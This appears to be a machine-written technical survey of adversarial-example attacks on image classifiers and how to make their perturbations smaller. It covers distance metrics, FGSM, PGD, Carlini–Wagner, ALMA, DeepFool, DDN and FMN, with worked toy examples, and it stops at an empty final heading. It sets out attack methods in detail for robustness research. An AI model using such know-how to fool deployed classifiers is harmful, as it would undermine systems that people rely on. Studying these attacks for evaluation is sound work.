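# Making adversarial perturbations less perceptible: attacks that generate smaller changes and methods that shrink existing ones

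## Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although the model classified the original correctly. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Most research concerns image classifiers, which use an image's brightness values to compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score as the label.

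*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It describes changes to photographs that people could hardly see, yet AlexNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits barely readable.

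Many attacks, which are procedures for finding adversarial examples, produce a perturbation much larger than is needed to cause the misclassification. Most researchers who address this design attacks that aim for a small or inconspicuous change from the start, while a smaller group shrinks the perturbation in existing adversarial examples.

An image with d brightness values can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the label changes. An adversarial example lies across the boundary from the original image, and the shortest perturbation that changes the label ends just beyond the boundary.

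At first, people were puzzled that the boundary lies so close to ordinary images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, one whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If each of n values changes by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so imperceptible changes to them can add up to a large change in the score.

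*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks, long the standard type for images. It shows that a network with random weights very probably has an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x of length ‖x‖, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. A single gradient step reaches it. The theorem makes small perturbations unsurprising, but it doesn't give their size for any deployed model, because it covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions.

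### Measuring the change

Three distances dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out together. For an original x, an altered input x′ and the perturbation δ = x′ − x:

- L0 = the number of positions i at which δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

L0 counts the changed values, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, not changed colour values, when they compute L0.)

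Take an image of four grey pixels with brightness 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose a classifier computes

s = 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 3x₄ − 3.4

and outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The original has s = 0.6, so it is a cat. Now darken the first pixel by 0.12 and the fourth by 0.05. The score falls to −0.15 and the label becomes "dog". The perturbation is (−0.12, 0, 0, −0.05), so its L0 distance is 2, its L2 distance is √(0.0144 + 0.0025) = 0.13, and its L∞ distance is 0.12.

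None of these numbers depends on what the picture shows. A change of 0.05 counts the same in a clear sky as in a gravel path, and Carlini and Wagner concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". Two other measures are designed to match human perception more closely. SSIM, introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004), compares local brightness, contrast and structure. It gives 1 for identical images and lower values for less similar ones. LPIPS, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), feeds both images through a neural network and adds up the weighted differences between their internal features. The researchers fitted it to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A lower value means the images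 are more alike.

### Two problems an attack can solve

An attack can optimize either the misclassification or the size of the change, and treat the other as a constraint. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, groups attacks by this choice. In the table, f(x) is the label the model gives to x, y is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.

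| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | maximise loss(x + δ, y) | minimise ‖δ‖ |
| Constraint | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) |
| Also required | every value of x + δ stays in the valid range | the same |
| What it returns | the most damaging input it found within the budget ε, which may or may not fool the model | a misclassified input as close to the original as it could find |
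| Usual measure | success rate at ε | mean or median size of the perturbation |

The size ‖δ‖ can be measured by any of the three distances. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in its L2 form and noted that solving it exactly is hard in general. One obstacle is that the label flips at the boundary and stays constant everywhere else, so the constraint has no useful gradient. The fixed-budget problem is appealing in good part because it avoids this by using the loss, which changes gradually.

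### FGSM and PGD

The two best-known fixed-budget attacks both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list that gives, for each brightness value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Networks compute it cheaply by backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes one step:

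x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, changing each input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε set to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered handwritten digits wrong.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

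xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε so that it differs by exactly ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM relies on a single linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the loss always ended at a similar value, although the end points were far apart.

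Nothing in either formula favors a smaller perturbation. In the toy classifier, all the weights are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 darkens each of the four pixels by 0.1 and lowers s from 0.6 to −0.4, although the label has already flipped by the time each pixel is 0.06 darker. PGD also changes the pixels more than necessary. Starting from the original with steps of 0.025, it crosses the boundary on its third step, reaches the edge of the budget on its fourth, and stays there for as long as it runs.

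| Perturbation of the toy image | L0 | L2 | L∞ | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, chosen by hand | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| FGSM or PGD with a budget of 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| FGSM with the smallest budget that works | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Shortest possible in L2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0 |

(The perturbations in the last two rows end exactly on the boundary, and a hair more would flip the label.)

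An attack can waste distance by going too far or by going in a poor direction. Cutting the FGSM budget from 0.1 to 0.06 removes the overshoot, but the L2 distance is still 20% above the minimum because FGSM changes all four pixels equally, even though the first has five times the influence of the second. The best direction depends on how distance is measured. Under L∞, the reduced FGSM perturbation is the smallest that succeeds, and the L2 optimum is larger.

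Real networks show the same thing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran FGSM on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and kept the smallest step that fooled it for each photograph. The median L2 distance was about 3.7 times that of DeepFool, which moves towards the nearest boundary, and about twice that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises distance directly. Measuring L2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it is built around L∞, but it does badly under L∞ too. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found, with 100% for a perfect match. On small colour photographs, under L∞ and with a search for the best budget, FGSM scored 62.9%, and APGD, a later variant of PGD, scored 97.5%. FGSM took 7.9 seconds and APGD took 711.5. As Carlini and Wagner point out, FGSM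 was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need gradients, and therefore access to the model's internals, which many attackers don't have. Brendel and colleagues classify attacks by the information they use. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient numerically by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. An attacker who sees only the final label learns only which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. Attacks with full access to the model are commonly called "white-box" and those with access only to inputs and outputs "black-box", a term that doesn't distinguish between scores and labels. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, treats the two separately.

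An attacker can also fool a model without querying it, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. The transfer rate varies widely. In a test by Szegedy and colleagues on two small digit classifiers, examples made for the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller one, while examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% in the larger.

The effort an attack takes is usually measured in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the attacked model. Checking whether a reduced perturbation still works takes one forward pass and needs only the predicted label. Even an attacker who sees nothing but labels can therefore shrink a perturbation by trial and error, provided the model will answer enough queries. An attacker who relies on transfer alone cannot make this check, and so has reason to leave the perturbation somewhat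 larger than necessary.

### Why smaller, and where to cut

The main scientific reason for wanting small perturbations is to measure robustness. A model's robustness at a given input is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and an attack can only give an upper bound on that distance. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.2, the distance is at most 0.2. An attack that finds larger perturbations than necessary therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and a defence can seem effective only because it was tested against poor attacks.

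Adversarial images can be useful in CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, often by asking visitors to recognise objects in pictures. Adversarial noise can stop a program from passing the test. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (Aksoy and Temizel, 2019) starts from the drawback that this noise also makes the pictures harder for legitimate users, particularly under time pressure. In a CAPTCHA, the perturbation can be visible as long as the picture remains easy to recognise.

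Stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see, as Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of the threat unless the perturbation's size is reported with it, and even size only approximates how noticeable the change is to a person.

A perturbation can be made smaller at three points. One is within the attack itself, which can include perturbation size in its optimisation objective, as minimum-norm attacks do.

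Another approach is to run the same attack again at lower strength. Cinà and colleagues do this with a line search for every fixed-budget attack in their benchmark. They halve the budget after a success and double it after a failure until they have one budget that works and one that does not, then search between the two for the smallest that works. Ten runs share a total of 2,000 queries. The method is crude, but with it APGD and a version of APGD that tries several wrong labels took the top two places under L∞ on the small photographs, ahead of every attack designed to minimise the perturbation.

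A perturbation can also be reduced after the attack has finished. Post-hoc shrinking takes the original and the adversarial example, reduces the difference between them, and checks that the model still gets the result wrong. It can be applied to examples from any attack, even one that can no longer be run.

In practice, generating smaller perturbations and shrinking existing ones overlap. Aksoy and Temizel reshape the noise after each run, weakening its colour component and fading it towards the edges of the picture, and then rerun the attack at lower strength for as long as it succeeds. With FGSM, rerunning and shrinking can be the same operation. Its direction depends only on the original image, so a second run at 60% of the budget gives the first perturbation scaled down to 60%, apart from the effects of clipping at black and white. PGD recomputes its gradient at every step, so a second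 run under a tighter budget may produce a perturbation that isn't a scaled copy of the first.

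## Attacks that trade distance against misclassification in one objective

The predicted label gives a minimum-norm attack no useful gradient. The oldest solution replaces the label with a loss that changes gradually, adds this loss to the distance, and minimises the sum. A weight c sets how much extra distance a given fall in the loss is worth. Finding a good c is most of the difficulty and takes most of the computing time.

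### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues made their adversarial examples this way. They chose a wrong label t in advance, which makes the attack "targeted", and minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping every brightness value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model confidently gives the label t. The attack takes its name from the optimizer, L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. They used a "box-constrained" version, which accepts a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

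Here the weight c multiplies the distance. If c is very small, the perturbation can grow until the attack succeeds, and if c is very large, the perturbation stays so short that the label never changes. The shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues' paper specifies the smallest such c, which looks like a slip, since that would give the longest perturbation. They looked for c with a line search, solving the whole problem again for each value. On 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 per brightness value, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

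This procedure approximates the shortest perturbation, because neural network losses aren't convex. With a convex loss, it would find the shortest perturbation exactly.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and replaced nearly everything inside it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The weight c now multiplies the loss, so its effect is reversed. A small c makes the attack fail, and a large c makes the perturbation too large.

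They keep the image valid with a change of variables. For each brightness value they introduce an unrestricted number wᵢ and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. The attack can then optimise w freely with Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next. Clipping the image after every step would disturb that momentum, and clipping inside the objective creates flat spots where the gradient is zero. In practice, the choice between tanh and clipping made only a modest difference. On handwritten digits, clipping after each step gave about the same distances as tanh, and clipping inside the objective gave distances about 18% longer.

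The loss mattered more. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Carlini and Wagner work with the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target t. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other class scores higher than the target, and zero otherwise. When f is zero, only the distance term remains, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original.

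They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 digits. With randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss and the one Szegedy and colleagues had used, gave perturbations about 25% longer than the chosen loss did. Three losses that compare probabilities directly succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images, because no single c works for them throughout the search. Along a straight line from an original to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near the original and steep near the boundary. For one candidate, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original and ½ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to move the search away from the original was therefore about a million times too large near the boundary.

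The parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the attack must go. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for the smallest perturbations. With a larger κ, the misclassification term keeps improving as the target class's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. This makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be to fool the attacked model, but helps the example transfer to other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

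The optimizer treats brightness as continuous, but image files store 256 levels, so its output has to be rounded. The perturbations are small enough for rounding to undo some of them. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner repair the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time.

The same method works badly for L∞, because a penalty on the largest change ignores all the others. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the optimiser can reduce one change while the other grows, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% each time all the changes fall below it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this attack could produce any chosen label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

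### Searching for the weight

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section, s = 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 3x₄ − 3.4, illustrates the search. The original image is a cat with s = 0.6, and a negative s means "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, we use s itself as the loss. The sum ‖δ‖₂² + c · s is smallest at δ = −(c/2) · (5, 1, 1, 3), which has an L2 length of 3c and lowers the score to 0.6 − 18c. The search below starts at c = 0.01, multiplies c by ten after the first failure, and then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

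| Run | c | L2 distance | s afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.42 | cat |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.300 | −1.20 | dog |
| 3 | 0.0550 | 0.165 | −0.39 | dog |
| 4 | 0.0325 | 0.098 | 0.02 | cat |
| 5 | 0.0438 | 0.131 | −0.19 | dog |
| 6 | 0.0381 | 0.114 | −0.09 | dog |
| 7 | 0.0353 | 0.106 | −0.04 | dog |

The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.10. In the first run, the distance term dominates, and the minimum of the objective lies on the cat side of the boundary. In the second, the misclassification loss dominates, and the perturbation is three times as long as the shortest one. Five more runs bring its length within 6% of 0.10.

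The Carlini–Wagner loss would remove this excess. With κ = 0, it equals s while the label is "cat" and zero afterwards, so moving further past the boundary does not reduce it further. On this linear classifier, any c above 1/30 would lead to a distance of 0.10 if the optimizer ran for long enough. On real networks c still matters, because a large c makes the first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. On a curved surface, the optimizer may then never reach the closest adversarial example.

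On digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded when c, the weight on misclassification, was below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 optimizer steps for each.

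The best value of c varies too much for a single fixed value to save this work. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on digits and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Models trained on adversarial examples to resist attack often needed higher values than ordinary models did.

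### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, the best earlier attack for that distance. Any wrong label counts as success for DeepFool, so they used their targeted attack's result for the easiest target label on each image. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Mean L2 distance | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.36 | 2.11 |
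| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had a smaller lead over DeepFool in the 2018 tests by Rony and colleagues, who used a different implementation of DeepFool and an untargeted version of Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the mean distances were 0.15 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.18 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the smaller mean, 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the photographs. The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 in 2016 therefore reflects the test set-up as much as the two methods.

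Carlini and Wagner's attack became famous for defeating defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that it did so by inflating the logits, whose average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. Softmax then produced values so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient was rounded to zero, leaving attacks based on probabilities without a usable gradient. Their attack avoids this problem by using the logits directly. It succeeded on every image, with mean L2 distances of 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Compared with undefended networks, the distance was only moderately larger on MNIST and about double on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use the attack as a reference, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it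 as more powerful than FGSM, more computationally demanding, and often a stronger benchmark for defences.

### The cost of the search and how ALMA avoids it

Rony and colleagues ran the attack with a common setting of nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, which took an average of 21,309 gradient computations per ImageNet photograph. Attacking 1,000 photographs took more than 35 hours on one graphics card. Cinà and colleagues found that some software libraries make the attack even slower by computing the gradients of the two logits separately. They had to shorten the attack's default runs to fit their limit of 2,000 queries.

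Much of this effort is repetition, because each new c requires another optimisation. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an attack called ALMA that adjusts the weight during a single run. It adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. That method solves one problem almost to completion before changing the weight, which is too slow for an attack, so ALMA changes the weight at every step.

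ALMA first measures how far the image is from being misclassified:

d = (logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

This margin is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. The division makes it insensitive to the kind of inflated logits that distillation produces. ALMA then minimises the distance plus a penalty on d. Two numbers control the penalty: a multiplier μ, which plays the role of c, and a parameter ρ, which sets how sharply the penalty reacts to d. At each step ALMA computes the slope of the penalty at the current d:

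- μ̂ = μ + 2μρd + ½ρ²d² if d ≥ 0
- μ̂ = μ / (1 − ρd)² if d < 0

It then moves μ part of the way towards that slope, to 0.9μ + 0.1μ̂ in runs of 1,000 steps. The weight on misclassification therefore rises while the image isn't yet adversarial and falls once it is, which gives the distance term more influence. For example, suppose μ and ρ are both 1. If d = 0.5, the image isn't yet adversarial, μ̂ is 2.125, and μ rises to 1.11. If d = −0.5, the image is adversarial, μ̂ is 0.44, and μ falls to 0.94.

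Moving μ only part of the way keeps it from jumping to high values, which would make the penalty outweigh the distance. On one digit, this smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and d has fallen by less than 5%. The step size stays constant until ALMA finds its first adversarial example, then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value as ALMA refines the result. ALMA returns the closest adversarial example it found.

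For each set of photographs, the 2020 paper compares ALMA with the Carlini–Wagner attack on three networks, two of which were trained to resist attack. Each distance below is the average of the three networks' median distances.

| | CIFAR-10: L2 distance | CIFAR-10: queries | ImageNet: L2 distance | ImageNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 0.40 | 156,000 | 0.57 | 135,000 |
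| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 16,000 | 0.57 | 14,500 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.40 | 200 | 0.38 | 200 |

ALMA mainly saves time on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it also finds much shorter perturbations, even with 100 steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a success rate of only 3% on one of the study's four digit classifiers, while ALMA with 1,000 steps succeeded on every image for all four. Neither attack is among the five best for L2 in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues.

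### Local optima and runs that stop early

Even a full search over c doesn't guarantee the shortest perturbation, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum even though a closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere. In the comparison above, running the Carlini–Wagner attack for ten times as many steps didn't improve its results on ImageNet, while ALMA found perturbations about 40% shorter. Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting from random points around the original, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Restarting makes a poor result less likely but multiplies the computation.

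A full run of the Carlini–Wagner attack can miss shorter perturbations, as Rony and colleagues found in 2018. They attacked each digit with three methods and kept the shortest perturbation. On an undefended network, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation was only 1% longer than the average of these shortest ones. On a network trained to resist attack, it was 23% longer (2.08 against 1.69).

The excess is more obvious when the optimization stops early. Suppose we attack the toy classifier using the real Carlini–Wagner loss with κ = 0 and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. With c = 0.5, the first step overshoots the boundary and produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.30. The loss is then zero, so the next four steps each shrink the perturbation by a fifth, to 0.24, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12. A run that ends after three steps returns a perturbation of 0.19, nearly twice the necessary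 length. With c = 0.05, the image approaches the boundary gradually and crosses it on the fifth step, at 0.101.

Short runs on real photographs show the same excess on a larger scale. Rony and colleagues gave the attack three budgets on ImageNet, and it fooled the network on every photograph each time:

| Carlini–Wagner budget | Gradient computations per image | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 63 | 1.58 |
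| 1 value of c, 100 steps | 48 | 0.99 |
| 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 21,309 | 0.47 |

They had tuned the step size and the starting c for the two smaller budgets, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference. The three budgets are equally good by success rate, but the smallest produces perturbations more than three times as long as the full search does.

Nguyen, Do Minh and colleagues, in *Method for Improving Quality of Adversarial Examples*, call part of a perturbation redundant if removing it leaves the adversarial example's label unchanged. They attribute redundant perturbations to local minima, and their method reduced the L2 distance of L-BFGS examples by about two thirds. A reduction this large suggests that many of these examples lay well past the decision boundary, either because c was poorly chosen or because the optimization had not finished. At a fully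 converged minimum on the boundary, undoing the change to any one pixel would normally restore the original label.

Aksoy and Temizel, who limit the number of iterations in the Carlini–Wagner attack, likewise reduced its L2 distances by 6% to 22% by reshaping the noise. They measured the reduced distances over red, green and blue values, as the attack does, so the attack had not found the shortest possible perturbation. They argue that an attack which minimises distance over these values may not be optimal when brightness and colour are separated, but that would not explain a reduction in the same distance.

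## Attacks that aim for the nearest decision boundary or tighten their own budget

Other minimum-norm attacks avoid the slow search for a weight. DeepFool estimates where the decision boundary lies and steps straight to it. DDN and FMN keep a budget, as PGD does, but change it while they run.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation has an exact formula. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b and the label depends on its sign, the shortest perturbation in L2 is

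r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

It moves x perpendicular to the boundary by a distance of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the score is 0.6 and the weight vector is (5, 1, 1, 3), which has length 6. The formula gives the perturbation (−0.083, −0.017, −0.017, −0.050), which has length 0.10, the L2 minimum.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the gradient gives a linear approximation around any point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula to this approximation, with the gradient in place of w. If the label hasn't changed at the new point, the attack computes a new approximation there and steps again. For two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, so the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02.

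With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class k:

distanceₖ = |fₖ(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

Here y is the original label. The attack steps towards the nearest boundary. For L∞ it divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries and changes every value by the same amount. On the four-pixel classifier that amount is 0.06, which is also the smallest budget at which FGSM works.

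On GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, and the average FGSM perturbation was 4.7%. Much of this 25-fold gap arose because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single budget for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. When Brendel and colleagues chose a separate FGSM step size for each photograph, the gap on ResNet-50 was about 3.7-fold. The L-BFGS attack produced perturbations much closer in size to DeepFool's but was far slower. On one CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS perturbations averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool's averaged 2.3% and took 1.1 seconds.

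Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the shortest perturbation. A small example shows what can go wrong. Take an image of two black pixels, and suppose that brightening them by u and v gives the score

s = 1 − u − v/2 − v²

The label changes when s falls below zero. The gradient at the start is (−1, −0.5), so DeepFool steps to u = 0.8 and v = 0.4. At that point s is −0.16, so the attack stops.

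| Perturbation of the two-pixel image | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| DeepFool, before the extra 2% | 0.894 |
| Same direction, cut back to the boundary | 0.784 |
| Shortest possible | 0.690 |

About half of the excess is overshoot, because the score falls faster than the linear approximation predicts. The rest comes from the direction. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that the second pixel gains influence as it brightens, and DeepFool stops before it can use that information.

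### DDN

DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", is the 2018 attack by Rony and colleagues. It carries on after its first success. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss at the current image and updates a perturbation δ and a length ε:

- δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
- ε ← (1 − γ) · ε if the current image is adversarial, and (1 + γ) · ε if it is not
- x′ = x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

The gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation, and the predicted label determines whether it gets longer or shorter. DDN therefore doesn't need a weight to balance distance against misclassification. Dividing the gradient by its length also avoids a problem with cross-entropy, whose gradient can be tiny at the original image and grow by orders of magnitude during the attack. After each step, DDN clips the image to the valid range and can round it to 256 brightness levels, so the final image can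 be saved as a file without further correction.

Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1 and set γ to 0.05. They chose this value so that 100 successful steps in a row would shrink the perturbation to a change of one brightness level in one pixel, the smallest change an image file can store. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

On the four-pixel classifier, the direction is right from the first step, and only the length needs adjusting. If ε starts at 0.2, it first rises to 0.21, because the original image isn't adversarial, and then falls by 5% a step. On the fifteenth step it is 0.1024, just above the minimum of 0.10. The next step takes it below the minimum, and the one after brings it back up to 0.1022. Each such pair of steps multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the oscillation moves ε closer to the minimum by 0.25% at a time.

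Each time DDN shortens the perturbation in the two-pixel example, it also turns the perturbation towards the second pixel. With a starting length of 0.9 and, for simplicity, a constant step size of 0.3, DDN has an adversarial perturbation of length 0.695 after seven steps, which is within 1% of the minimum.

The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful perturbations when any wrong label counts.

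| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.362 |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| DeepFool | 1.97 | 0.180 | 0.380 |

DDN with 100 steps attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under ten minutes, while the full Carlini–Wagner search took more than 35 hours. DDN failed on 0.4% of the photographs with 100 steps and on none with 300. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the digits, and the mean distances exclude those failures. On the photographs, however, DeepFool's median distance was 0.27, smaller than DDN's 0.32. DDN's rounding may account for part of that difference.

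### FMN

DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the loss L, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, which is negative once the model is wrong. At each step it first sets a new budget:

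| State of the attack | New budget ε |
|---|---|
| It has not found an adversarial example yet | ‖δ‖ + L / ‖∇L‖ |
| It found one earlier, but the current image is not adversarial | (1 + γ) · ε |
| The current image is adversarial | (1 − γ) · ε, or the shortest distance found so far if that is smaller |

The first row contains DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, so FMN needs no starting budget. The measure of the gradient's size must match the chosen distance, so L∞ again requires the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. On the four-pixel classifier, FMN's first estimate would be exact, 0.10 under L2 and 0.06 under L∞. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that tunes the attack's settings automatically, instead starts with an unlimited budget so that the first steps can explore without a size limit.

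FMN then takes a gradient step and projects the result back inside the budget:

δ ← Π( δ − α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ )

DDN rescales every perturbation to length ε, whereas FMN shrinks only those longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders the search under other distances, especially those that favour changing few values. For L0, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest changes and resets the rest to zero. FMN also reduces γ to 0.0001 over the run, so the budget oscillates less and less around the boundary.

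An attacker can also start FMN from an image that the model already labels differently. The attack then uses its first ten steps for a line search between that image and the original, and its remaining queries to refine the result.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on networks trained to resist attack, with about 1,000 queries per run and one group of settings for each dataset. On three CIFAR-10 networks, FMN's median L2 distances were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.91, and DDN's were 0.66, 0.77 and 0.91. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with its search cut short, produced 0.86, 1.00 and 0.99. FMN's advantage was much larger under L0, where it needed to change 11, 17 and 16 values, while the best earlier attack tested needed to change 28, 44 and 32. On one robust digit classifier, however, FMN did worse than DDN, with a median L2 distance of 1.56 against 1.15. Pintor and colleagues attribute this to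 noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images.

### Stopping PGD at the first success

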